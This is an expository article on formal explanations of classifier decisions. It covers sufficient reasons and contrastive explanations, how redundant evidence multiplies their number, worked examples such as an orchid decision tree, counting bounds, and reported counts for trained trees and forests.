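# Many sufficient reasons for one classifier decision: how redundant evidence multiplies them, and what to report

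## What a sufficient reason is

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes, such as applicants into admitted and rejected, or pictures of digits into ten numerals. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain the outputs of such systems, and one of its basic questions is which parts of an input produced a given decision. A sufficient reason answers this question exactly. It is a set of the input's features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. A decision can have many sufficient reasons, and the definition provides no way to choose among them.

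Suppose a classifier outputs yes if feature 1 or feature 2 is on, and both are on in the input. Each feature guarantees the yes by itself, because the other could be switched off without changing the output. The decision therefore has two sufficient reasons, {1} and {2}, which share no features. An input with only feature 1 on has one sufficient reason, {1}, so the number of reasons depends on the input as well as the classifier.

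### The definitions

The classifier f takes any input x with features numbered 1 to n, and xᵢ is the value of feature i in x. The instance v is the particular input whose classification we want to explain, and vᵢ is its value for feature i.

A set S of features is a sufficient set if every input that agrees with the instance on S gets the same class as the instance:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

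A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that no longer guarantees the decision once any one of its features leaves it:

S is sufficient, and for every i in S the set S∖{i} is not.

To check that a sufficient set S is minimal, we only need to test removing one feature at a time. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more of the input leaves a subset of the same inputs to check. So if any smaller part of S were sufficient, S minus some single feature would be sufficient too.

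A contrastive explanation concerns change instead of guarantee. It is a set Y of features that, if free to vary while everything else stays put, allow the decision to change, and no smaller part of Y would do:

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y and f(x) ≠ f(v), and no proper subset of Y has this property.

In the two-feature case the only contrastive explanation is {1, 2}, since both features must switch off before the yes becomes a no.

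For a given decision, a necessary feature belongs to every sufficient reason, a relevant feature belongs to at least one, and an irrelevant feature belongs to none. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or".

The guarantee must hold for literally every input, including combinations of values that never appear in practice. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) point out in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* that this tends to make reasons longer than a human reader would like. The guarantee also covers only the class, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) stresses that a reason leaves open how confident the model is across the inputs that share it.

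Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove that every decision of a classifier with yes/no features has at least one sufficient reason. The set of all features is always sufficient, because it leaves nothing to vary, and removing superfluous features one by one must eventually leave a set in which every feature is needed. (For a classifier that always outputs yes, that set is empty.) The argument needs inputs of a fixed size, so it also applies to tables and fixed-resolution images. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, show that it fails for text and graphs when an explanation is a piece of the input and a longer input may contain that piece. For example, "great" is positive and "not great" is negative, so even the whole text "great" does not guarantee its own label.

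### Where the notion comes from, and its names

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced these sets to explain classifiers that compute a probability from the features and compare it with a threshold. They convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of feature tests that gives the same output as the classifier on every input, and read the explanations off the diagram. They call the sets prime implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. In logic, a prime implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and from which no condition can be removed without losing that guarantee.

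One of their examples is a small university admissions classifier with four features: work experience, first-time applicant, passed the entrance exam, good grades. An applicant with all four gets in, and there are three reasons for it:

- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, first-time applicant and exam;
- first-time applicant, exam and good grades.

Any two of these reasons share a feature, but no feature is in all three. The second is sufficient because, without good grades, the applicant's probability of admission falls to 0.56, still above the required threshold of 0.50. The number of reasons grows quickly even with few features. One congressman's record of 16 votes had 30 sufficient reasons for being classified as Republican.

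Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same notion through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the class and the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, so they call the results abductive explanations, which later papers shorten to AXp. Their method doesn't need a decision diagram. It works for any classifier that can be written as constraints for an automated solver, and they demonstrated it on neural networks. Whether the name fits is still disputed, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, defend the link to logical abduction against recent criticism.

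The name "sufficient reason" in this sense comes from Darwiche and Hirth, but usage varies. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) note in *ExplAIner* that some of the literature uses "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, even one with superfluous features, and "minimal sufficient reason" for a set with none. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, use "minimal sufficient reason" for a sufficient reason with the fewest features. The unambiguous name for that is the smallest reason. In the admissions example, none of the three reasons has a superfluous feature, but only work experience with good grades has the fewest features.

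### An orchid tree, worked by hand

Audemard and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a decision tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids. It tests four yes/no features: x₁, the flowers are fragrant; x₂, the plant has one or two leaves; x₃, the flowers are large; x₄, the plant is sympodial, meaning that it grows by successive side shoots and not from a single main stem. Written as a formula, the tree outputs yes exactly when

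x₄ and (x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)).

The instance (1, 1, 1, 1) is a plant with all four features. The tree tests all four before it outputs yes, so an explanation read off the path would list all of them. That list is a sufficient set but not a sufficient reason, because some of the features can be removed and the rest still guarantee the output.

Any sufficient set must contain x₄, because the classifier outputs no for any plant without it. It must also make the bracketed part of the formula true, which takes either x₁ or both x₂ and x₃. So there are two sufficient reasons, {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

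The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of features that turn the yes into a no when switched off. Switching off x₄ is enough by itself. Otherwise the bracket has to fail, which requires switching off x₁ and either x₂ or x₃. The sets are therefore {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

A program can get the same three sets directly from the tree, which has seven paths that end in no. For each path, it collects the features whose values in the instance differ from those the path requires. For example, a path that requires x₁ off and x₂ off yields {x₁, x₂}. The seven sets are {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄}, {x₂, x₃, x₄}, {x₂, x₄}, {x₃, x₄} and {x₄}. The program then deletes every set that contains a smaller one, which leaves the three contrastive explanations.

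The list of reasons and the list of contrastive explanations determine each other, because each consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of them. For the reasons {x₁, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, {x₄} is a minimal hitting set because x₄ is in both. Any other minimal hitting set must leave out x₄, so it needs x₁ to hit the first reason and either x₂ or x₃ to hit the second. The contrastive explanations are therefore {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}.

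We can recover the two reasons by finding the minimal sets that hit {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Any such set must contain x₄. If it also contains x₁, it hits all three, so one reason is {x₁, x₄}. If it does not contain x₁, it needs both x₂ and x₃, so the other reason is {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that for every instance of every classifier they consider, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. They derive this from a result on the diagnosis of faulty systems that Raymond Reiter published in the 1980s, but there is a short direct argument. Suppose a sufficient set S and a contrastive explanation Y had no feature in common. Freeing Y would leave all of S fixed, so the decision could not change, but by definition freeing Y allows it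 to change. So every sufficient set hits every contrastive explanation. Conversely, suppose a set S hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then freeing the features outside S allows the decision to change, so some contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S, which contradicts the assumption that S hits them all. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

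The rule also holds in the admissions example. The minimal hitting sets of its three reasons are the five pairs of its four features other than first-time applicant and exam. An applicant with all four features can lose those two and still be admitted on work experience and grades.

### How a program finds one reason

The standard method starts with all the features of the instance and tries deleting them one at a time. After each deletion, a sufficiency check calls a solver to search for an input that agrees with the instance on the remaining features but gets a different class. The feature stays out if the solver proves that no such input exists, and goes back in if the solver finds one. Once every feature has been tried, those that remain form a sufficient reason.

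A single pass is enough, with one check per feature. A feature is put back when the decision could change without it, even with many other features still held. The decision could still change when fewer features are held, so no feature needs to be tried twice. For a decision tree each check is quick, because it only has to find whether some path to the opposite output is compatible with the features held. For a neural network, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva translate the whole network into linear constraints with some yes/no variables and give them to an optimisation solver, which is far more work. The loop around the check has hardly changed since, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes the same attribute-by-attribute removal for neural networks.

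Suppose the method tries to remove x₁ from the orchid's features first. The remaining features, x₂, x₃ and x₄, guarantee a yes, so x₁ stays out. Removing x₂ next would leave x₃ and x₄, which don't guarantee a yes because a plant that lacks both x₁ and x₂ gets a no, so x₂ goes back. The same happens with x₃, and x₄ can never be removed. The result is {x₂, x₃, x₄}.

If we instead try removing x₂ first, x₁, x₃ and x₄ remain. We can leave x₂ out because x₁ and x₄ together guarantee the yes. We must then keep x₁, because the bracket can fail with both x₁ and x₂ removed. We can remove x₃, since x₁ satisfies the bracket by itself. The result is {x₁, x₄}.

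The two runs use the same tree, plant and method, and differ only in the order in which they try to drop features. Any sufficient reason can be produced by trying all the features outside it first. Each of those can be dropped because the whole reason is still kept, and after that none of the reason's own features can be dropped. If a program goes through the columns of a table from left to right, its explanation therefore depends partly on how someone arranged the columns.

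### Why none of them is the reason

The two reasons for the orchid are both true. The plant has all the features in both. Features x₁ and x₄ guarantee the yes whatever x₂ and x₃ are, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ guarantee it whatever x₁ is.

The reason {x₁, x₄} allows a person to ignore x₂ and x₃, while {x₂, x₃, x₄} allows a person to ignore x₁. Ignoring all three would leave only x₄, which does not guarantee the decision. In the two-feature classifier, combining the reasons this way would mean ignoring the entire input. Whether a feature can be ignored depends on which others stay fixed, and a bare list such as "fragrant flowers, sympodial" does not show this. A reader might conclude from the list that leaf number and flower size played no part in the decision, but the other reason contradicts that.

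Length can break the tie in the orchid's case, where {x₁, x₄} is shorter, but it does not always do so. Yu and colleagues explain the output of a small boosted-tree model, a sum of several decision trees, that predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000 a year. For one man, the prediction has exactly two reasons, his education with his weekly hours and his education with his marital status. Both have two features, and Yu and colleagues see no easy way to judge which is better without some further measure of importance.

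In Darwiche and Hirth's theory, one may say that a classifier decided "because" of a set of features only if that set is the sole sufficient reason for the decision. Their example is an admissions classifier that accepts anyone who passed the exam and also has applied before, has high grades or has work experience. Susan is a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has high grades but no work experience. Her only sufficient reason is the exam with high grades, so she got in "because" of those two features. Greg passed, has applied before and has work experience, but doesn't have high grades. He has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with work experience, so the theory doesn't allow "because" for either. If the classifier also accepted a rich hometown as the second requirement, and Susan came from one, she too would have two sufficient reasons.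 One could then no longer say she got in "because" of her exam and grades, although nothing about her had changed.

Greg's complete reason, which favours neither of the two reasons, is that he passed the exam, and he had applied before or had work experience. This statement is exact and unique up to logical equivalence, but it is no longer a list of features because it contains an "or".

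## How redundant evidence multiplies reasons

The decision about Greg has two sufficient reasons because his earlier application and his work experience each satisfy the same requirement. This kind of redundancy is the general source of extra reasons. A decision has more than one sufficient reason exactly when some contrastive explanation contains two or more features. The decision then stays the same if any one of those features is lost, but can change if all of them are free to vary. If every contrastive explanation is a single feature, those features together form the only sufficient reason.

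How many reasons the redundancy produces depends on how the classifier combines the features.

### Adding and multiplying

If a classifier outputs yes when at least one of k features is on, and all k are on, the decision has k sufficient reasons of one feature each. A classifier that requires all k features to be on has only one sufficient reason for a yes, which contains all of them.

Now suppose the features come in k pairs, and the classifier outputs yes exactly when every pair has at least one member on. Again all the features are on. A set that guarantees the yes must contain at least one member of every pair, because otherwise both members of some pair could be off. A second member from the same pair is superfluous, so a sufficient reason contains exactly one member of each pair. There are two independent choices per pair, which gives 2ᵏ sufficient reasons. Three pairs give 8, ten give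 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion.

The number of reasons depends on the order of "and" and "or". If the classifier instead outputs yes when at least one pair is complete, the same 2k features give only k reasons, one for each pair.

Both results follow from a general rule. Suppose two classifiers g and h use separate features, neither classifier always gives the same output, and both output yes on the instance.

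- For "g and h", the numbers of reasons multiply. A set guarantees the yes exactly when its features from g guarantee g and its features from h guarantee h, so every reason joins one reason for g to one reason for h.
- For "g or h", the numbers add. A set guarantees the yes exactly when it guarantees g or guarantees h. If it guaranteed neither, some input could make g fail and, because the features are separate, make h fail at the same time.

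For a decision of no, the counts are reversed. If all k features are off, the rule "at least one on" gives no for a single reason, that every feature is off, while the rule "all k on" gives no for k reasons, since any one feature being off is enough.

The rule stops working when the parts share features. Suppose each of the k pairs consists of the same feature c and a partner of its own. The classifier then outputs yes if c is on or if all the partners are on, and the 2ᵏ reasons shrink to two. A less tidy case appears in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021). An applicant passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, comes from a rich hometown and has applied before. The classifier admits this applicant for four reasons. All four contain the rich hometown, and the rest of each is one of these pairs:

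- exam and grades;
- exam and work experience;
- exam and earlier application;
- grades and work experience.

The minimal hitting sets of these reasons are the contrastive explanations: {hometown}, {exam, grades}, {exam, work experience} and {grades, work experience, earlier application}. There are 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to pick one feature from each. But the exam, grades and work experience each belong to two of the sets, so many of the picks are duplicates or contain superfluous features, and only four reasons remain. The number of reasons never exceeds the product of the sizes of the contrastive explanations, and equals it when no two of them share a feature.

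When contrastive explanations share features, the reasons are generally hard to count. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, consider decisions whose contrastive explanations all have two features. Such a decision can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each feature and a line joining the two features of each contrastive explanation. The reasons are then the minimal sets of points that touch every line. A graph of k separate lines gives 2ᵏ reasons and a triangle gives three, but counting these sets in an arbitrary graph is #P-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

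Even finding one more reason can be hard. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) describes a classifier that outputs yes if both features in at least one of k pairs are on, or if a second formula over the same features holds. When every feature is on, each of the k pairs is an obvious reason for the yes. Deciding whether any other reason exists is NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true.

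### Adding up evidence

Some classifiers only count how many features are on. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when at least t of its n features are on, and that s features are on in the instance, with s at least t. Fixing an off feature at off doesn't help guarantee a yes, so reasons contain only features that are on. Any t of these s features guarantee a yes, and fewer than t don't. The reasons are therefore all the sets of t features chosen from the s, and the number of them is the binomial coefficient C(s, t). With 20 features on and a threshold of 10, there are 184,756 reasons.

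A no works the same way with the off features. The output is no when at least n − t + 1 features are off, so an instance with s on, where s is below t, has C(n − s, n − t + 1) reasons. For 20 features and a threshold of 10, the counts are:

| Features on | Output | Features in each reason | Number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 11 | 167,960 |
| 5 | no | 11 | 1,365 |
| 9 | no | 11 | 1 |
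| 10 | yes | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | yes | 10 | 11 |
| 15 | yes | 10 | 3,003 |
| 20 | yes | 10 | 184,756 |

The closest decisions have a single reason each, because every feature that supports the output is needed. The clearest decisions have the most reasons. In this classifier, then, a large number of reasons indicates a clear decision, so a large number can't be taken in general as a sign that a classifier was nearly undecided.

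### The most reasons a decision can have

No sufficient reason contains another, because the larger one would have superfluous features. This property alone limits how many sufficient reasons a decision over n features can have, and the deletion method from the previous section gives a way to prove the limit.

There are n! orders in which the method can try to drop the n features. If it tries all the features outside a given reason first, it returns that reason. For a reason with k features, k!(n − k)! orders do this, since the n − k outside features can come in any order, followed by the reason's own k features in any order. The method returns only one set for each order, so no order belongs to two reasons. The orders that belong to all the reasons together therefore number at most n!. Each reason takes up the fewest orders when k is half of n, rounded up or down if n is odd. Dividing n!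 by that smallest number gives the limit:

number of reasons ≤ C(n, ⌊n/2⌋),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is half of n rounded down.

This is Sperner's theorem, a 1928 result about any collection of sets in which none contains another, and a standard proof of it counts orders in the same way. *Counting inequivalent monotone Boolean functions* (2012) states the bound for monotone functions, whose output never goes from yes to no when a feature switches on. Such a function over n features has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) minimal terms, which are the minimal sets of features that make it true when switched on. Audemard and colleagues note in one of their proofs that the complete reason is monotone if we read "on" as "has the instance's value". Its minimal terms are the sufficient reasons, so the same bound applies to them. The bound doesn't require yes/no features, because a reason is a set of features whatever values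 they take.

The admissions classifier uses four features, so a decision can have at most 6 sufficient reasons. The decision for the applicant with all four features had 3. A decision based on the congressman's 16 votes can have at most 12,870, and his had 30.

The limit can't be lowered, because some classifiers reach it. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes one that outputs yes if at least ⌊n/2⌋ of its n features are on. When all the features are on, every set of ⌊n/2⌋ features is a reason. The number of reasons grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, so each added feature almost doubles it. The 184,756 reasons in the table are the most that any decision over 20 features can have.

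They also prove that there is exactly one minimal set of features that settles the output for every input, not just for one instance. If the output never depends on anything outside a set S, or on anything outside a set T, then it depends only on the features that S and T share. The unique minimal set is therefore the list of features that the classifier uses. For the half-of-n classifier, that is all n features, which explains very little. Uniqueness also requires an absolute guarantee. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that if a set only has to settle the output with a certain average probability, the number of minimal sets can again grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n.

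### A decision tree that fits on a page

Even a small model that is easy to understand can have many sufficient reasons for one decision. In a full decision tree of depth d, every path from the top to an output has d tests. The tree has 2ᵈ − 1 tests in total, and we suppose that each one uses a different yes/no feature. Each test in the bottom row leads to one yes output and one no output.

Take an instance on which every subtree gives the same answer, say yes. That is, if we started the instance at any test in the tree and followed its values down, it would arrive at a yes. Let N(d) be the number of its sufficient reasons. Then

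N(1) = 1 and N(d) = N(d − 1) + N(d − 1)².

A tree of depth 1 has a single test, which is the only sufficient reason. For a tree of depth d > 1, call the top test r. The two subtrees below r each have depth d − 1 and have no tests in common. We call the one the instance enters the visited subtree. We treat sufficient reasons that contain r separately from those that don't.

- If it contains r, the input always goes into the visited subtree. The rest of the reason then only has to guarantee that subtree's yes, and it must do so without superfluous features. There are N(d − 1) ways to do this. We can't drop r from any of these sets, because the input could then go into the other subtree, where nothing is held.
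- If it does not contain r, the input may go into either subtree, so the reason has to guarantee a yes in both. It consists of one reason for each subtree, and any two can go together, which gives N(d − 1) × N(d − 1) ways. Dropping a feature would break the guarantee in the subtree it belongs to.

The two cases together give the formula. In the smallest interesting tree, r leads to a test p if it is on and to a test q if it is off, and both p and q lead to yes if they are on. With all three on, the reasons are {r, p} and {p, q}. From there the numbers grow quickly:

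| Depth | Tests in the tree | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,806 |
| 6 | 63 | 3,263,442 |

The tree of depth 6 fits on one printed page, and a person can classify any instance by answering six questions. Those six answers are one of the 3,263,442 reasons. The longest reasons have 32 features, and one of them consists of all the tests in the bottom row, which guarantee a yes whichever path the input takes.

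The recursion comes from Audemard and colleagues, who use it to show that a tree over n features, with a depth of only log₂(n + 1), can give an instance at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) reasons, rounded down. Their proposition, as printed, wrongly claims this for every instance. The proof in their appendix combines the reasons of the two subtrees, which is only possible if both subtrees give the instance the same answer. For example, the tree with r, p and q outputs yes when r and p are on and q is off. A reason without r would also have to guarantee a yes from q, which is off, so {r, p} is the only reason, although the formula gives a minimum of two.

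When the two subtrees disagree, every reason contains r, and there are only as many reasons as for the visited subtree. If the subtrees disagree at every test on an instance's path, the path is the only reason. In the tree of depth 6, this is true of one instance in 32, counting every combination of the 63 feature values once. The subtrees below any given test agree for half of all combinations, so the average number of reasons M(d) follows M(d) = M(d − 1) + M(d − 1)²/2. At depth 6 the average is about 324, while the printed proposition requires at least 431,439 for every instance. An instance has 3,263,442 reasons only when all 32 bottom tests give the same answer, which happens for about one instance in two billion.

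The claim holds for at least one instance, but not for every instance as stated. This is enough to show that a tree people can read may produce more reasons than anyone could read, but it is little help in estimating the number in typical cases. Real inputs are not spread evenly over all combinations of feature values, and trained trees often test the same feature in several places, so the usual number has to be measured.

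### A 21-feature example

The half-of-n classifier and the full tree give large numbers, but their reasons are hard to compare by eye. A smaller classifier is more useful for testing what to report. It has 21 yes/no features: z, a₁ to a₁₀ and b₁ to b₁₀. It outputs yes if

z is on, or every pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) has at least one member on.

We might imagine an office that approves an application if the director has signed it, or if the applicant meets ten requirements, each of which can be met with either of two documents. All 21 features are on in this instance, so the director has signed and the applicant has handed in all twenty documents.

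The rule for adding and multiplying gives the number of reasons. The part before the "or" has one reason, {z}. The part after it is an "and" of ten pairs, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 reasons, each with ten features. The two parts share no features, so their counts add, and the decision has 1,025 sufficient reasons. No reason includes both z and a document, because z alone is sufficient.

Bassan, Huang and Katz use the smallest classifier of this shape, "x₁, or x₂ and x₃", as an example. It has one short reason (x₁) and one longer reason (x₂ and x₃). With ten requirements, each of which either of two documents can meet, there are 1,024 longer reasons and still only one short one.

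The total is far below the limit of 352,716 for 21 features, and it depends on how much of the evidence in the instance is redundant:

- If z is off, the 1,024 reasons made of documents remain.
- If z is on but b₁ is off, a₁ has to be in every reason made of documents, so there are 512 of those and 513 reasons in all.
- If z is on and all ten b features are off, there are two reasons, {z} and the ten a features.
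- If z is on and some pair has both members off, {z} is the only reason.

These counts apply when every combination of the 21 values is possible. Dependencies between features can change the counts. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give an example in which a dependency alone creates a huge number of reasons for a classifier that uses only one feature.

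The instance with everything on has 1,025 sufficient reasons but only ten contrastive explanations. Turning the yes into a no requires switching off z and both members of some pair, so the contrastive explanations are the sets {z, aᵢ, bᵢ}. For the instance with all 21 features off, the two lists are swapped. The output is no, and holding any one of the ten sets {z, aᵢ, bᵢ} at off guarantees it, so that decision has ten sufficient reasons. It has 1,025 contrastive explanations, one for each minimal way to turn the no into a yes.

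## How many reasons trained classifiers have

Audemard and colleagues counted the sufficient reasons for the decisions of decision trees trained on real data from 90 standard public datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts and trained ten trees, leaving out a different part each time. They then tested each tree on up to 100 random instances from the part left out, for a total of up to 1,000 instances per dataset, and counted the sufficient reasons for its decision on each one. They trained the trees with CART, a common algorithm that repeatedly adds the yes/no test that best separates the classes, and did not limit their depth.

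### Counting reasons without listing them

Listing the reasons one by one is infeasible if there are billions of them, so Audemard and colleagues build a logical formula with exactly one solution per reason and count the solutions.

This works because the reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, which a program can quickly extract from a decision tree. The formula has one variable per feature, which is true if the feature is in the set. It is satisfied when the set hits every contrastive explanation and each feature in the set is the only one in the set that hits some contrastive explanation. For the orchid from the first section, it has two solutions, one for each reason.

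A program called D4 then converts the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The parts below each "and" share no variables, and the alternatives below each "or" exclude each other, so D4 can count the solutions in one pass by multiplying at every "and" and adding at every "or". The circuit can be exponentially larger than the tree, but within a limit of 100 seconds per decision, D4 finished every count on 87 of the 90 datasets, with a median time of at most one second on each. On the other three, Adult (which concerns people's incomes) and two datasets on bank marketing, D4 ran out of time on between 150 and 336 of the 1,000 decisions in each.

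### From 16 reasons to hundreds of trillions

MNIST is a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier's decision on one of these digits had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues show two of these reasons, which differ in many pixels.

The next table shows nine of the twelve datasets for which they print detailed results, omitting the three where D4 ran out of time. The second column gives the average number of different yes/no tests in a tree, and the third gives the median length of a reason found by the deletion method.

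| Dataset | Tests in a tree | Features in a reason | Median number of reasons | Largest number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 46 | 6 | 16 | 444 |
| Contraceptive | 89 | 11 | 20.5 | 4,272 |
| Farm ads | 265 | 20 | 1,177.5 | 921,895,392 |
| Recidivism | 148 | 14 | 10,387 | 9,734,080 |
| Spambase | 265 | 15 | 15,712 | 2,535,069,312 |
| Christine | 426 | 12 | 63,108 | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 268 | 22 | 7,392,384 | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ |
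| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 251 | 19 | 14,849,376 | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| Lending loan | 1,131 | 16 | 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9.4 × 10³⁰ |

The medians range from 16 reasons for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to hundreds of trillions for the loan dataset. The number of reasons also varies widely between decisions from the same dataset. For telling a 3 from an 8, the largest count is more than a million times the median. Audemard and colleagues chose these datasets from among those with many instances or many features, so the counts in the table are probably higher than is typical of all 90 datasets.

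### What separates the datasets

The length of the reasons doesn't explain the differences in their number. Reasons for loan decisions typically have 16 features, compared with 20 for farm ads, but loan decisions have hundreds of billions of times as many reasons.

A better guide is how much choice the reasons leave. Every reason has to include the necessary features, so the reasons for a decision can differ only in features that are relevant but not necessary. A typical COMPAS decision has 16 relevant features, of which 3 are necessary, so 13 are optional. If we remove the necessary features from every reason, it is still true that none of the remaining sets contains another. The limit from the previous section therefore applies to the optional features alone, and 13 of them allow at most C(13, 6) = 1,716 reasons. A typical decision between 3 and 8 has about 85 optional features, which raises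 the limit to about 3 × 10²⁴. (These figures combine separate medians, so they are only a rough guide.)

This is also why short reasons can be so numerous. A typical reason for a 3 or an 8 has 19 features, and about 8 of them are necessary. The other 11 can be chosen from 85 features in about 2 × 10¹³ ways. Most of these choices don't guarantee the decision, but a tiny share is enough to give millions of reasons.

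Audemard and colleagues also attribute the huge counts to the gap between relevant and necessary features, but that gap can't be the whole explanation. Farm ads, recidivism and spambase all have between 54 and 59 optional features in a typical decision, but their median counts range from about 1,200 to about 15,700. The count also depends on how the tree combines the features, as in the examples with "and" and "or".

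Pictures of digits probably have so many optional features because neighbouring pixels carry much the same evidence. An 8 has strokes on the left where a 3 is open, and a tree can detect them at many pixels.

The number of reasons also depends on the size of the tree. With no limit on depth, the trees for the recidivism dataset grew to almost 14,000 nodes on average, yet they classified only 63% of new instances correctly, so much of such a tree must reflect chance patterns in the training data. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, limited their trees to a depth of 6. On 20 datasets, including Adult, with 100 test instances each, their program listed every sufficient reason for every decision of a single tree within 100 seconds. With Audemard and colleagues' unlimited trees, at least one decision on Adult had more than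 10²⁵ reasons, too many for any program to list.

### Counting tests or counting columns

Audemard and colleagues treat each yes/no test in the tree as a feature, rather than each column of the original table. If a tree compares a person's age with 30 in one place and with 40 in another, those tests are two features, which can make one reason look like several.

Suppose a classifier outputs yes if a person is at most 30, or is at most 40 and has a low income. It outputs yes for a 25-year-old with a low income. If reasons consist of tests, this yes has two reasons: "at most 30" alone, and "at most 40" with "low income". If reasons consist of columns, it has only one, age, because fixing the age at 25 guarantees the yes, while fixing only the income at low does not.

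Counting reasons over tests instead of columns can give a much larger number. The Adult trees contain 2,975 different tests on average, but the version of Adult that Yu and colleagues use has only 12 columns, and a decision over 12 features can have at most C(12, 6) = 924 reasons, whatever the classifier. So most of the 10²⁵ reasons on Adult must come from different tests on the same few columns. The difference is probably smaller for the digits, because each pixel is its own column and the trees use only about 250 tests for 784 pixels.

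### Listing the reasons of tree ensembles

Many practical classifiers combine a large number of trees. A random forest takes a majority vote among its trees, and a boosted-tree model adds their scores. Audemard and colleagues' counting method starts from contrastive explanations that a program can read off the paths of a tree. An ensemble of trees has no single set of paths, so programs generally have to search for its reasons one at a time.

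The search that Yu and colleagues use for boosted trees keeps a list of the reasons found so far and repeats these steps:

1. Find a new minimal hitting set Y of the reasons on the list.
2. Ask a solver whether the decision can change when only the features in Y are free.
3. If it can, Y is a contrastive explanation, and the program records it so as not to propose it again.
4. If it can't, the features outside Y are sufficient, and the deletion method shrinks them to a reason. This reason is always new, because Y has a feature in common with every reason on the list.

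The program has found all the reasons when no new hitting set remains. For the orchid, the list starts empty, so Y is empty, and the deletion method might return {x₂, x₃, x₄}. The next Y could be {x₂}. Freeing x₂ can't change the decision, and shrinking the other three features gives {x₁, x₄}. The remaining hitting sets are {x₄}, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. All three are contrastive explanations, so the search ends after five rounds. Each round produces either one reason or one contrastive explanation, so the search takes at least as many rounds as there are reasons.

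Yu and colleagues trained models of 25 shallow trees per class. On 11 datasets in table form, with between 6 and 15 columns, decisions had between 1.40 and 33.33 reasons on average, and listing them all took less than two seconds. For images they had to reduce the pictures to 10 × 10 pixels. They explained 15 pictures from each of three tasks, and the averages were:

- 15,782 reasons for telling a 1 from a 3, which took about four hours per picture;
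- 4,028 reasons for telling a 1 from a 7, which took just under two hours;
- 8,803 reasons for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays, which took about two hours and 24 minutes.

The program found roughly one reason per second. At that speed, listing 14.8 million reasons, the median for the decision trees that tell 3 from 8, would take almost six months. At the full size of 28 × 28 pixels, Yu and colleagues stopped the search after two hours and judged faster methods against the reasons it had found.

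In a follow-up from late 2023, Yu and colleagues also ran the search in the opposite direction, keeping a list of contrastive explanations and proposing candidate reasons that share at least one feature with each of them. Over 75 inputs, a mix of 10 × 10 pictures and short texts such as news headlines, this search took 54 minutes on average to find every reason, compared with more than five hours in the original direction. The faster search makes small pictures manageable, but it still takes at least one round per reason.

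### Random forests in 2026

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) convert a whole random forest, including its vote, into a circuit from which a program can quickly derive the complete reason for any decision. The sufficient reasons then follow from the complete reason. The conversion is the slow step, and took about 53 minutes per class for one forest of 25 trees.

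They counted the reasons for up to 100 decisions on each of 19 datasets. The forests had between 9 and 100 trees with a depth of at most 4. On 13 datasets the average was below 7 reasons per decision. The other six had averages between 29 and 761:

| Dataset | Columns | Trees | Average number of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Magic | 10 | 32 | 5.97 |
| Segment | 19 | 12 | 28.91 |
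| Wine | 13 | 25 | 40.33 |
| Waveform | 21 | 9 | 44.62 |
| Twonorm | 20 | 10 | 122.36 |
| Ring | 20 | 25 | 132.04 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 761.00 |

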